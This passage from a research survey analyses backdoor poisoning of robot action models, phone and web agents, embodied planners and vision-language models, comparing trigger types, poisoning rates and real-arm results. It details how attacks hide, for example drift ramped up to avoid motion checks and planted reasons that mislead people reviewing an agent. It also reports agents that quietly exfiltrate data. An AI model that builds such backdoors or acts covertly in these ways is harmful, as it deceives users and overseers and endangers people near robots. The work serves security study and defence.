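SilentDrift, by Xu and colleagues (a different team from DropVLA's), makes a robot miss by a little. It exploits the run of movements, called an action chunk, that many robot models carry out before looking again. Many of these models describe each movement as a change from the current position. If x is the position of the robot's hand and u is the next movement, then

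x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t)

If each movement has a small added error δ, then after a chunk of K movements the hand is off by the sum of the errors, δ(0) + δ(1) + … + δ(K − 1). An error of one millimetre per movement becomes five centimetres after 50 movements, enough to miss a bowl. A robot that looked again after every movement would have a chance to correct itself.

In simulation, the attack was considerably stronger when the robot made movements in chunks of four rather than one at a time, and longer chunks added less and less. Having the robot look more often would not be a complete defence, because the poisoned model learns to drift whenever the trigger is in view, and a new image that still contains the trigger can prompt more drift.

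Xu and colleagues add the drift only when the hand is close to its target, and they increase it gradually from zero because a sudden jump could set off a check on the robot's speed or acceleration. If the largest added movement is m and the drift lasts for T steps, the total error is about mT/2, since the curve they use averages half its maximum. The gradual version worked about as well as a constant offset, so the size of the total drift causes the failure, and the gradual start only helps to hide it. Their formula makes the added movement largest at the end of the altered stretch, after which it stops. A motion check might therefore still detect the end of the drift, even if it misses the beginning.

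In SilentDrift, poisoning one episode per task, or about 2% of the data, gave a reported attack success rate of 93.2% on VLA-Adapter, a small robot model with half a billion parameters, and 92.7% on π0. These rates measure the relative drop in task completion when the trigger is present. VLA-Adapter completed 95.3% of its tasks without the trigger and only about 6% with it. The attacker chooses the direction in which the robot's hand drifts, but the success rate doesn't measure where the hand ended up. SilentDrift therefore shows that an attacker who can only alter training data can cause failures that look like near misses, which is weaker control than making the robot complete a chosen task.

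If a robot misses a cup by a few centimetres, its owner will probably blame the calibration rather than suspect tampering, as they might if it suddenly dropped the cup or picked up the wrong box. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists this kind of temporal drift as a separate effect from targeted hijacking and untargeted deviation. All of SilentDrift's results come from simulation, where there is no sensor noise and the motors carry out commands exactly. On a real robot, ordinary errors of the same size could either hide the drift or cancel part of it.

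### From simulation to real arms

Several teams have tested their attacks on physical robots, with very different results.

| Attack | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, DropVLA | 98.7% to 99.8% (OpenVLA, image trigger) | 20% of 200 trials (π0-fast) | The gripper opens on cue |
| Li and colleagues, BackdoorVLA | 48.2% or 43.2% (π0-fast) | 50% of 200 trials (π0-fast) | The robot follows the attacker's trajectory |
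| Huang and colleagues (needs control of training) | 80.3% (π0.5) | 57.5% of 80 trials (π0.5) | The robot finishes the attacker's task |
| Zhou and colleagues, GoBA | 97.0% (π0), 58.4% (OpenVLA) | None reported | The robot finishes the attacker's task |
| Xu and colleagues, SilentDrift | 93.2% (VLA-Adapter), 92.7% (π0) | None reported | The robot fails its own task |

DropVLA seems to lose most of its effectiveness outside simulation. Xu and colleagues tested it on a real seven-jointed Franka arm, using a small cube as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 4%, more than ten times the lowest rate that had worked in simulation. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. They point out that although the cube stayed still on the table, its position in the camera image changed as the robot moved. That fits the simulated position test well. But the real trials also used a different robot model and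 a different trigger, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the cube's position.

Li and colleagues also report 20%, for an attack they call TabVLA, which was DropVLA's earlier name. The two papers share several authors, and their descriptions match on the arm, robot model, cube, poisoning rate, tasks and number of trials. The papers probably report the same experiment, so the two figures should count as one result rather than as a replication.

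BackdoorVLA did better on the same type of arm with the same model, succeeding in 50% of trials. Li and colleagues describe the real-world results as lower than those in simulation. That is true of the average over all three models, but the real-world result for π0-fast alone is slightly higher than either simulated average. This suggests that a backdoor can still work on a physical robot. It does not show that backdoors work more easily there than in simulation, because the real-world tasks were simple ones, such as putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate.

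On real arms, BackdoorVLA's whole trajectory oddly worked more often than DropVLA's single action, even though the single action was much easier to plant in simulation. This may be because BackdoorVLA's trigger included a phrase in the instruction as well as the cube, and camera movement doesn't affect the phrase. Timing may also matter, since DropVLA needs the model to respond to the cube while the robot is carrying something, whereas BackdoorVLA's trigger is present from the start of the task. Nobody has tested these explanations separately on a real arm.

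Physical robots are also less reliable even without an attack, which limits how often any attack that requires a complete task can succeed. BackdoorVLA's poisoned robot succeeded at only 60% of its ordinary tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, an unpoisoned robot succeeded in 50 of 80 ordinary trials and the poisoned one in 48. With the trigger present, the poisoned robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, almost as often as it completed its ordinary tasks. It failed its instructed task in 72 of those 80 trials, but the unpoisoned robot had also failed 30 of its 80 trials without a trigger.

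There is less evidence about GoBA. *TMT* (2026), a paper about detecting robot backdoors, ran the attack on a real WidowX arm with π0.5. The detection rates it reports don't show how often the robot completed the attacker's goal.

Attacks on industrial arms have the highest success rates on real hardware. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, attacked a FANUC arm and an xArm 6 that sorted screws by colour or collected machine parts. The triggers were ordinary workshop objects. Each poisoned demonstration kept most of the original recording and changed one segment. In the examples they show, the robot drops a screw or a roll of solder wire while lifting it, so the attack is closer to DropVLA, which triggers a single action, than to attacks that substitute a different task.

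| Arm | Task | Ordinary task completed without the trigger | Attack succeeded with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC | Sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC | Collecting parts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm 6 | Sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm 6 | Collecting parts | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 trials, compared with one in five for DropVLA. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, which was only five episodes. They attacked a smaller kind of policy that maps camera images to movements and takes no language instructions, so their results may not carry over to vision-language-action models.

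The camera may be an important difference. The triggers appeared in a view from above the workspace. If that camera was fixed, as such cameras usually are, an object left in one spot would have stayed in the same part of the image throughout the task. DropVLA's cube moved within the image, and the simulated position test suggests how much this can weaken an attack. A factory cell with a fixed camera and a repetitive layout might therefore be an easier target than a home robot that moves around.

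That is a guess from two experiments that differ in many other ways, and ten trials per condition is very few. Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Even 56% is well above 20%, though, and the attack needed only five poisoned recordings.

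## How do poisoned examples change the choices of agents that read screens and scenes?

Agents that operate phones and computers choose taps and keystrokes based on screenshots, much as robots choose movements based on camera images. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, the current screenshot and the session history, then writes its next action as text, which ordinary software carries out. The phone agents in *AgentRAE* can click a point, type, scroll, return to the home screen or declare the task complete, among other actions.

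Ye and colleagues write an action as a = (A, C), where A is the type of action and C is its position on the screen. Some agents use one model to choose both. Others use a planning model that writes something like "click the search button" and a separate model that turns this description into coordinates. Visual grounding is the task of locating the right element. Many agents also write a short reason for each action.

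Poisoning can corrupt any of these outputs. An agent with poisoned grounding has the right plan but clicks in the wrong place. Other attacks make the agent choose a different action, such as uploading a photo. An attacker who also controls the agent's stated reason can make the action look justified to anyone who checks.

### Clicking in the wrong place

VisualTrap, the attack by Ye and colleagues, corrupts grounding. A grounding model learns from screenshots paired with descriptions of elements and their coordinates. Each poisoned example has a small patch of visual noise in the screenshot and coordinates that point to the patch. The description is unchanged and can be of any element, so the model learns to ignore it whenever the patch is present.

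Unlike DropVLA's mark, the patch appeared at random positions in training. The model has to output the patch's position, so it cannot rely on a fixed one.

Ye and colleagues trained two open vision-language models, Qwen2-VL with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 65,000 grounding examples from phone and web screens, 10% of which were poisoned. The poisoned models pointed to the patch in 94.1% and 94.8% of tests, compared with 3.3% and 2.0% for unpoisoned models. Poisoning changed their accuracy on clean screens by less than one percentage point. LLaVA-NeXT, a model with no earlier training in grounding, pointed to the patch only 60% of the time, but it found the right element on only 41% of clean screens.

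The backdoor carried over to agents built on the poisoned models. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean phone and web tasks with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Agents built on the larger model then clicked on the patch in 86% to 91% of phone tests and 97% to 98% of web tests. On clean steps, their success rate was within 2.5 points of that of agents built on an unpoisoned model. Ye and colleagues caution that retraining all the parameters might remove the backdoor. In one example, an agent was supposed to search eBay for a MacBook and ignore the cookie notice, but it accepted the cookies when the patch was on the "Accept All" button.

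In another test, an unpoisoned GPT-4o wrote the plans and a poisoned model located the elements. The agent clicked on the patch in 82% to 88% of web tests, so a capable planner is little protection if another model decides where to click.

On desktop screens, the patch misled this split agent only 39% to 42% of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest that shrinking the much higher-resolution screenshots to fit the model distorted the patch. That is plausible, because the same backdoor had worked in about 97% of the earlier grounding tests on desktop screens, which were also absent from its training data.

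An attacker needed only access to the training data to corrupt the grounding model. To corrupt the fine-tuned agents, the attacker also needed the victim to build them on that model. All the tests used stored screenshots with patches added to randomly chosen elements, so they do not show whether a person using the device would notice the patch or stop the agent.

### Altered pictures and untouched text

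Someone who compared VisualTrap's descriptions with their coordinates could notice a mismatch. VIBMA, by Wang and colleagues, avoids this mismatch by altering only the screenshots, leaving even the recorded reasons unchanged. Its trigger is also absent from the training data and appears only once the agent is in use.

Wang and colleagues tried to plant four behaviours in open models, using two collections of Android screens, RICO and AITW. The mildest was checking the time needlessly. The other three were uploading a photo, calling a contact after the user had asked the agent not to call anyone, and opening the settings app when the user had only asked what was on the screen.

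With a fixed patch as the trigger, the agent checked the time in 93% of triggered tests on RICO and opened the settings app in 83%. On AITW, the figures were 90% and 75%. The settings attack did the most damage to ordinary behaviour. On AITW, it reduced the share of clean inputs that the agent handled correctly from 93% to 72%, a drop that a developer would probably notice. The time-checking attack reduced it only to 91%.

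The researchers scored the agent's stated reason separately only in the settings attack. The agent gave the attacker's chosen reason in 68% to 80% of triggered tests, depending on the trigger and the data. Reading an agent's explanations is therefore an unreliable way to catch this kind of attack, because the attacker can plant the explanation too.

VIBMA needs a lot of poisoned data. With 10% of the data poisoned, the lowest rate that Wang and colleagues report, a moving-ball trigger worked in 80% of tests. Poisoning 20% raised this to 87%, and poisoning 50% brought no further gain. The attacker also needs the victim's pre-trained model, and the attack might be much weaker with a different one.

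Cropping the screenshot reduced the success rate of the moving-ball attack from 87% to 73%, probably because it sometimes cut off part of the trigger. Resizing and compression had less effect. The tests did not include live users. The researchers used GPT-4 to write instructions for the RICO collection because it has none.

### Waiting for the right moment

An attacker who uses a visual trigger has to get it onto the victim's screen. Cheng and colleagues avoided this in AgentGhost by building triggers from ordinary use. The agent misbehaves only when the user asks for a certain kind of task and the session reaches a certain state. That state can be an earlier action, something on the screen such as a pop-up, or how far the task has progressed. The agent then takes one harmful action, such as sending out details of the device, and returns to the user's task. The user has little reason to suspect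 anything because the task still gets done.

The main tests used OS-Atlas, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and recordings from two sets of phone tasks, AndroidControl and AITZ. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the agent produced the exact harmful action in 99.7% to 100% of triggered steps. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at rates above 5%, but was much weaker at rates of 1% or below.

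Poisoning had little effect on ordinary performance, though the drop was sometimes larger than the reported 1%. On AndroidControl, when the agents received an instruction for every step, the poisoned agent got 76.4% of clean steps exactly right, compared with 75.8% for an unpoisoned one. When they received only the user's overall goal, which is closer to normal use, the poisoned agent chose the right type of action in 82.9% of steps, compared with 86.0% for the unpoisoned one.

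Cheng and colleagues also trained a model without AgentGhost's extra loss term, and the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. The model's exact accuracy on clean steps was 74.4%, 1.4 points below the unpoisoned agent's, while the two older attacks lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The extra loss term therefore explains little of AgentGhost's advantage over those attacks. That advantage probably comes mostly from the choice of triggers and the way the researchers built the poisoned examples. An attacker with access only to the training data could probably plant this backdoor too.

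These tests compared the agent's output with recorded steps and did not run whole sessions on live phones. The harmful actions require an agent that can call tools in the background, so an agent that can only tap and type could not carry them out in the same way.

### Notifications as triggers

With AgentGhost, the attacker has to wait for the user to do something that activates the backdoor. *AgentRAE* describes a backdoor that an attacker could activate remotely by sending the victim a message. The trigger is the app icon in the notification, and each icon prompts a different action. A series of messages from different apps could steer the agent through several steps.

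The notifications look almost the same except for a tiny icon, so the model can easily learn to react to the notification's frame and ignore the icon. The attack therefore has a separate first phase for telling the icons apart. The researchers compared this two-phase method with ordinary training on poisoned screens, using two open agents, SeeClick and OdysseyAgent. The table shows the average attack success rates. The versions of OdysseyAgent differ in how the researchers divided the tasks between training and testing.

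| Agent | Ordinary training, three icons | Two phases, three icons | Ordinary training, seven or nine icons | Two phases, seven or nine icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 72.1% | 95.6% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| OdysseyAgent, split by app | 82.4% | 95.9% | 19.6% | 92.2% |
| OdysseyAgent, split by task | 36.6% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| OdysseyAgent, random split | 76.3% | 90.2% | 34.5% | 89.3% |

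The 95.6% figure for SeeClick comes from the results table in *AgentRAE*, but the paper's text gives 92.5%. With ordinary training, adding more icons sharply reduced success for two versions of OdysseyAgent and more than doubled it for the third. The reason isn't obvious, so chance differences between training runs may have played a part.

Poisoned data alone therefore produced a working backdoor in some cases, but not a dependable one. Better data might make it more dependable. When the researchers skipped the first phase but kept their other changes, three icons worked in 76% to 86% of tests on OdysseyAgent. One of those changes added harmless notifications to the clean examples, which an attacker without control of training could also do. The amount of poison is a bigger obstacle. For OdysseyAgent, the researchers made 5,000 poisoned screens per icon from 5,000 clean ones, far more than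 someone could add to a shared data set unnoticed. About 2,000 per icon were enough for 91% success.

The backdoor would also be hard to hide on a real phone. With the larger sets of icons, harmless notifications set off one of the attacker's actions in 11% to 25% of tests. The researchers call this rare, but many phones receive dozens of notifications a day. Ordinary training caused more false activations on average, in 14% to 88% of tests.

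For comparison, the researchers showed unpoisoned agents notifications containing written instructions. This prompt injection worked less than 3% of the time. The agents completed only 0% to 12% of whole tasks even without poisoning, so the results may not carry over to the much more capable agents now in use.

A model trained on screenshots of one resolution still took the attacker's action in 87% to 94% of tests at three other resolutions. But all the tests used stored screenshots. According to *AgentRAE*, notifications usually stay up for two to five seconds, and agents take a screenshot every two to three seconds, so an agent on a live phone could miss a short notification.

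### Planners that read a description of the scene

Some driving and household agents choose a high-level step, such as "change lane" or "pick up the plate", and leave the detailed movements to other software. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, attacked planners that receive the scene as a written description. Their framework, BALD, compares three ways to set off a backdoor:

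- **Trigger words:** The attacker inserts an unusual phrase into the planner's input while it is running.
- **A scenario:** The attacker arranges a particular situation in the world, for example by putting a grey bin in front of the car.
- **Retrieved knowledge:** The attacker adds true statements containing the trigger words to a database that the planner consults. When the planner meets a similar scene, it looks up the statement and reads the trigger.

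All three require a model that has already learned the backdoor during fine-tuning. The driving tests used a highway simulator and descriptions based on nuScenes, a collection of real street scenes. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Trigger words, both tests | Scenario, highway | Scenario, street | Retrieved knowledge, highway | Retrieved knowledge, street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
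| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 95.1% | 78.0% | 100% | 35.5% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 74.2% | 86.0% | 96.8% | 35.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 100% | 100% | 36.0% | 95.2% | 35.5% |

Trigger words worked every time, but they require access to the running system. The scenario trigger is more practical because it doesn't need that access, though it is less reliable. Jiao and colleagues put its success rate above 65%, but it was 36% for PaLM 2 on street scenes.

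The retrieved-knowledge attack succeeds only if the planner looks up the poisoned statement and then acts on it, so

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(attack | retrieved)

On street scenes, the second probability was 100% for every model, but the first was only 35.5%. All three models share the 35.5% figure because the retrieval system was separate from the planner. On the highway, the poisoned statements described a rare and specific scene, and the retrieval system found them far more reliably.

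The scenario trigger was hard to limit to the intended scene. With the simplest poisoned data, GPT-3.5 took the attacker's action in 94% of street scenes with the trigger, but also in 96% of similar scenes without it, such as one with a green mailbox instead of the grey bin. Rewriting the recorded reasoning to sound natural and adding similar scenes with the proper action reduced mistaken activations to 10%, but the attack then worked only 18% of the time.

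Jiao and colleagues restored the attack by changing the recorded reasoning again. The model now began by writing whether the scene satisfied an invented rule about grey bins, then reasoned normally or maliciously depending on the answer. Success rose to 78%, with 12% false alarms. Unlike the stated reason in VIBMA, which helps to hide the attack, this reasoning helps determine when the model attacks, and anyone reading it would see the strange rule.

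The backdoor sometimes made ordinary driving decisions worse as well. With the scenario trigger, GPT-3.5 made the right choice in 78% of ordinary highway scenes, compared with 100% after clean fine-tuning. Backdoors that used trigger words caused almost no such drop.

In BALD, the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it. But the fine-tuning was ordinary, and the researchers used the developers' own services for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so someone who could supply enough of the training data could probably plant the same backdoors. With trigger words, poisoned data equal to 7.5% of the clean set was enough for a success rate of almost 100% on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

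The tests give little evidence of whether a planner would recognise the object through a camera, because another model had already converted the pictures to text. All three planners are also several generations behind current models.

### An object that starts a plan

BadVLMDriver, a 2024 attack by Ni and colleagues, uses physical objects, such as a red balloon, to trigger backdoors in driving models that process images directly. Zhan and colleagues argue that such a trigger looks much the same each time and produces only a single wrong output. A household robot, by contrast, may see an object from many angles, in different light or partly hidden, and a harmful task may take many steps.

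In the BEAT attack, the robot carries out its instruction until it sees a certain object, then follows the attacker's plan. In one simulator, the plan was to pick up a knife and put it on the sofa, and in the other it was to pick up a vase and drop it. Successful attacks took an average of nine steps. The training data showed the trigger objects in many rooms and positions.

Zhan and colleagues added a contrastive second stage of training to reduce the false activations that ordinary fine-tuning caused. This stage used pairs of examples with the same instruction and history but different pictures, one with the object and one without. It trained the models to prefer the attacker's action when the object was present and the proper action when it was absent. In the table, the number before each arrow is the result of ordinary fine-tuning, and the number after it includes the second stage.

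| Model and simulator | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacker's task completed | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, OmniGibson | 10% → 18% | 47.6% → 77.9% | 7% → 0% |
| Qwen2-VL, ALFRED | 17% → 34% | 40.2% → 59.2% | 22.5% → 0% |
| InternVL3, OmniGibson | 11% → 23% | 46.5% → 74.1% | 50% → 0% |
| InternVL3, ALFRED | 16% → 26% | 69.0% → 80.8% | 81.3% → 0% |
| GPT-4o, OmniGibson | 23% | 32.4% | 10% |
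| GPT-4o, ALFRED | 14% | 55.8% | 19.5% |

To measure whether the backdoor started at the right moment, the researchers used an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of activations that were correct) and recall (the share of trigger appearances that activated the backdoor):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second stage raised this score by up to 39 points, from 0.562 to 0.951 for InternVL3 in OmniGibson. Zhan and colleagues link this gain to limited backdoor data, but the figures come from their main comparison. In a separate test of Qwen2-VL with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the second stage made the attack more than five times as successful.

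Recognising the object and completing the plan were partly separate skills. When the researchers skipped ordinary fine-tuning and used only the contrastive stage, Qwen2-VL recognised the object in OmniGibson with an F1 score of at least 0.985. But it completed the attacker's task in only 58% to 68% of tests and its ordinary tasks in 3% to 4%.

The second stage requires control of training. The GPT-4o results are the closest to a test of poisoning a commercial model through data access alone, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support the second stage for images and the attacker could only upload examples. The attack worked, but it noticeably reduced ordinary performance. In ALFRED, the poisoned GPT-4o completed 14% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 36% after clean fine-tuning. The attacker also supplied the entire fine-tuning set, which a contributor to someone else's data could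 not do.

Most of the models completed the attacker's task far more often than the user's. This may be because the attacker's task was always the same while the user's tasks varied, rather than because the backdoor made the models more capable. All the tests ran in simulators where the agent chose from a list of ready-made actions, so a real robot would also have to grasp and carry the knife.

The knife triggered the backdoor even in settings that were absent from the training data. When Zhan and colleagues put it in bathrooms, gardens, garages and other such places, the robot started the attacker's plan 92.3% of the time. The test covered only 27 tasks in five scenes, and the figure counts every plan the robot started, whether or not the robot finished it.

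## When text and image triggers are combined, which one does the model learn?

DropVLA and BackdoorVLA can both use a mixed-modality trigger, with one part in the instruction and the other in the camera image. In most experiments, the model learns mainly one part rather than the pair, and which part it learns varies between experiments.

Researchers disagree partly because they test for this in different ways. They can train separate models on a text trigger, an image trigger and a combined one, which shows how easy each is to plant but not which part of the combined trigger a model responds to. To find that out, they can train a model on the combined trigger and test it with one part removed.

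### DropVLA: the mark beats the word

Xu and colleagues trained DropVLA models with a mark in the image, an ordinary word added to the instruction, or both as the trigger. The table shows how often the gripper opened in response, averaged over three training runs.

| Episodes poisoned | Mark only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.67% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.83% | 66.67% | 99.67% |
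| 0.31% | 98.67% | 31.17% | 98.17% |

Each model learned the trigger word almost perfectly or hardly at all, a split that is not visible in the averages. Fewer runs learned the word as the poisoned data became scarcer. At the lowest poisoning rate, the standard deviation across runs was 53 percentage points. Each run had 200 trials, so its success rate must be a multiple of half a percentage point. The only results that fit the published mean and standard deviation are one run at 92.5% and two at 1% or less. At a poisoning rate of 1.25%, the same reasoning gives two runs at 99.5% or more and one at 0.5%.

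At the two lower rates, the trigger word failed in three of six runs, while the image mark worked in all six. This suggests the mark was easier to learn, but six runs of each is not many.

The removal test shows more clearly that a model trained on both triggers relied on the mark and barely used the word. When Xu and colleagues left out the word, the gripper still opened in all 200 trials, but when they left out the mark and kept the word, it opened in only 1%. The model could have learned the word, which worked in every run at a 5% poisoning rate when it was the only trigger.

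In DropVLA, the visual patch alone was enough to activate the backdoor, even in the model trained on both the patch and specific words. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* incorrectly says that DropVLA requires both at the same time.

The word may still have helped a little when the mark was in an unfamiliar place. With the mark in the centre of the image, the attack worked in 31% of trials on the model trained on both the word and the mark, compared with 0.5% on the model trained on the mark alone. The difference could also be due to chance variation between the two trained models, and Xu and colleagues don't report testing the displaced mark without the word.

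The trigger word also failed to carry over to new tasks. On LIBERO's goal suite, the word-only backdoor worked in one of 138 trials (0.72%), while the combined one worked in 109 of 110. Xu and colleagues suggest that differently worded instructions may be responsible. The tasks in the training suite all involve putting a bowl on a plate, so the model had seen the word in only one kind of sentence.

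### BackdoorVLA: the phrase beats the object

Li and colleagues found the opposite order. They trained BackdoorVLA with only its phrase, only its object, or both, again at a poisoning rate of 4%. Averaging their results over the three robot models gives these success rates:

| LIBERO suite | Phrase only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 90.7% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| Spatial layout | 85.3% | 69.8% | 75.2% |
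| Goals | 55.4% | 18.4% | 48.9% |
| Long tasks | 35.3% | 17.0% | 28.1% |
| Average | 66.68% | 46.21% | 58.40% |

The phrase beat the object in all 12 combinations of model and suite, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that adding the object makes the phrase less effective. The combined trigger did worse than the phrase alone in seven of the 12 cases, better in four and equally well in one. Li and colleagues attribute its lower average to interaction between the two inputs during learning. But their two sets of π0-fast results differ by as much as 13 points, so some of the gaps between the combined trigger and the phrase may be noise.

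The phrase was easier to plant, but because these models were trained separately, the results don't show which part the combined model relied on. They do fit the earlier guess that the phrase helped BackdoorVLA on a real robot arm, where DropVLA had only a cube as its trigger.

### BackdoorVLM: the text does nearly all the work

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark of backdoors in vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. These models are not agents, but robot models such as OpenVLA are built from similar parts. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones (1%).

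The researchers planted five behaviours in the model. Three were refusing to answer, adding a fixed sentence to the answer, and complying with a harmful request. The other two, which depend more on the picture, were calling a car a banana and describing the Mona Lisa instead of the picture provided. The table shows a removal test for the simplest combined trigger, a rare word and a small patch of visual noise.

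| Behaviour | LLaVA: text part | LLaVA: image part | LLaVA: both | Qwen: text part | Qwen: image part | Qwen: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Added sentence | 99.3% | 0% | 99.2% | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Harmful request | 99.9% | 0% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 3.6% | 99.6% |
| Car becomes banana | 74.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 29.8% | 5.7% | 38.8% |
| Mona Lisa | 98.7% | 0% | 98.7% | 97.9% | 0% | 98.5% |

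Combining the text and image parts had more effect when the model had to rename an object. With a different trigger, which blended a pattern into the important regions of the picture, LLaVA called the car a banana in 47.7% of tests with the text part alone, 8.3% with the image part alone and 62.5% with both. The combined rate was slightly higher than the sum of the separate rates (56.0%), but most of the effect still came from the text.

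### What the poisoning rate explains

DropVLA's trigger word and BackdoorVLM's image patch were both unreliable at low poisoning rates and worked well at higher ones. The word worked in every run at 5%. The patch, used alone, made LLaVA refuse in 0% of tests at a 1% rate and in about 99% at 5%. An experiment that used only a low rate could easily miss a trigger that works at higher rates.

Li and colleagues also tested DropVLA, at a poisoning rate of 4%. The word triggered the backdoor in 94.92% of trials on average, the mark in 88.25%, and both together in 93.5%. They describe this as an advantage for text, but it comes almost entirely from SpatialVLA, where the word scored 95% and the mark 73.75%. On OpenVLA, the mark was slightly ahead, at 97% against 94.5%. Although they checked for a robot left in a static state rather than a gripper that opened within 0.05 seconds, the mark's large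 advantage on OpenVLA had nearly disappeared at this higher poisoning rate.

The poisoning rate explains much of the size of the gap between the triggers. It doesn't explain which trigger is stronger, because at low rates the text was weaker in DropVLA and the image was weaker in BackdoorVLM. It also doesn't explain BackdoorVLA's results, where the phrase was clearly the stronger trigger at 4%.

In BackdoorVLM's tests at a 1% poisoning rate, a patch used as the only trigger became much more effective over the first few passes through the training data. When the patch was paired with a word, the patch's own success rate stayed near 0% even after five passes, so lack of exposure can't be the only reason the model ignored it.

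### Other possible explanations

No experiment has varied the trigger, the behaviour and the model separately while keeping the poisoning rate fixed. The conclusions below are inferences from studies that differ in several ways at once.

DropVLA's mark was probably easier to learn than BackdoorVLM's small patch because it was always in the same place, while the patch appeared at random positions. Size also seems to matter. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a picture blended over the whole image made LLaVA refuse in 97.3% of tests and Qwen in 64.3%, far more often than the small patch did. BackdoorVLM suggests that models associate large changes with the backdoor more easily. But size isn't sufficient, since a faint wave pattern that also covered the whole image worked in 0% of tests on LLaVA and 14% on Qwen.

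Keeping the image trigger in a fixed position isn't enough to make a model learn it either. One of BackdoorVLM's combined triggers kept its patch in the same corner, and the patch by itself still didn't make either model refuse. However, that test paired the patch with a rare word, while DropVLA used an ordinary one.

DropVLA's mark appears only when the gripper has to open, but the published procedure puts the trigger word in the episode's instruction. If the word was also present while the robot was still reaching for the object, it would have appeared alongside ordinary gripper commands, making it a poorer signal, as in the toy case. BackdoorVLA replaces all the movements in an episode, so its trigger phrase always appears with the attacker's actions.

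The behaviour an attacker wants can also limit how much more poisoned data helps. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the small patch made LLaVA refuse almost every time, but made it describe the Mona Lisa in only about 60% to 65% of tests. BackdoorVLM kept the image encoder frozen in most of its tests. When the researchers trained the whole model, the Mona Lisa attack worked in 98.4% of tests. Freezing the encoder may therefore put image triggers at a disadvantage, at least for behaviours that depend on the picture.

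In most LIBERO suites, the robot can tell its task from the scene alone, without the instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without language completed 90.2% of tasks in the spatial suite and 99.6% in the object suite, but only 9.8% in the goal suite, where several tasks share the same scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenVLA-OFT. When the instructions were unreadable, the model completed 61% to 64% of spatial tasks, but only 10% to 13% of tasks that could be identified only from the instruction.

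Other robot models do the same. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified π0 that received only a generic command such as "do something" completed 96.2% of object tasks but only 5.4% of goal tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) shows a policy making nearly the same movements when its instruction is replaced with a meaningless string of letters.

DropVLA's main models learned from the spatial suite, where the tasks depend little on the details of the instruction. This may be part of why the trigger word was unreliable. How much a task depends on its instruction could also help explain the largest gap between text and image triggers in BackdoorVLA. On the goal suite, where OpenVLA needs the instruction to do the task, the trigger phrase worked in 100% of trials and the trigger object in 5.3%. The gaps for the other two models on that suite were only 7 and 10 points,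 so much of the support for this explanation comes from a single model.

A model that ignores ordinary wording can still learn a trigger word. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses visual triggers because it considers robot models "vision-dominant" and predicts that they would probably ignore a text trigger. In BackdoorVLA, however, the trigger phrase worked better than the trigger object, even in the object suite, where the instruction is almost unnecessary. Poisoned examples train the model to respond to one new word, whether or not it needs the rest of the sentence. Vision may not always dominate normal behaviour either. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that shortcuts in the instruction can override a robot model's visual input.

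A text trigger is also a very regular signal, because a given word usually reaches the model as the same numerical code, whereas the codes for a small patch in an image can change with the rest of the image. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a robot backdoor worked in 67% of tests with the trained text marker and 69% with a lower-case, spaced version, but never with ordinary phrases of similar meaning. The model had learned the marker's form, which is easier than learning a concept.

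### How one part can crowd out the other

When two signals always appear together, the training loss doesn't favour using both. Suppose a simple model adds up the evidence for the attacker's action:

z = w(text) × s(text) + w(image) × s(image)

Here s is a signal's strength, and w is the weight the model has learned to give it. Both weights start at zero. Each training step raises them in proportion to their signals' strengths, so each signal's contribution, w × s, grows in proportion to s². If the text signal is twice as strong as the image signal, it ends up providing 80% of the evidence, and if it is three times as strong, 90%. Once z is large enough, the loss is close to zero, and further training teaches the model almost nothing more about the weaker signal.

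Real networks are far more complicated, but this would explain why DropVLA's word and BackdoorVLM's patch could each work alone but do almost nothing after being trained as part of a pair. It also means the same attack could depend on the word in one model and the mark in another.

In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) report an extreme version of this effect in image editors and call it "backdoor modality collapse". They poisoned InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. It is a diffusion model, which means it produces images by gradually removing noise. The triggers were a word in the instruction and a visible addition to the picture, such as a pair of glasses, and they made the model produce the attacker's chosen image.

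For each combination of triggers, the researchers calculated a score v, the output's similarity to the attacker's image minus its similarity to the correct one. They then measured how much the text trigger contributed, averaging its effect with and without the image trigger:

text contribution = ½[v(text) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(image)]

The formula for the image contribution swaps the two triggers. A separate measure shows whether the pair does more than the sum of its parts:

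interaction = v(both) − v(text) − v(image) + v(neither)

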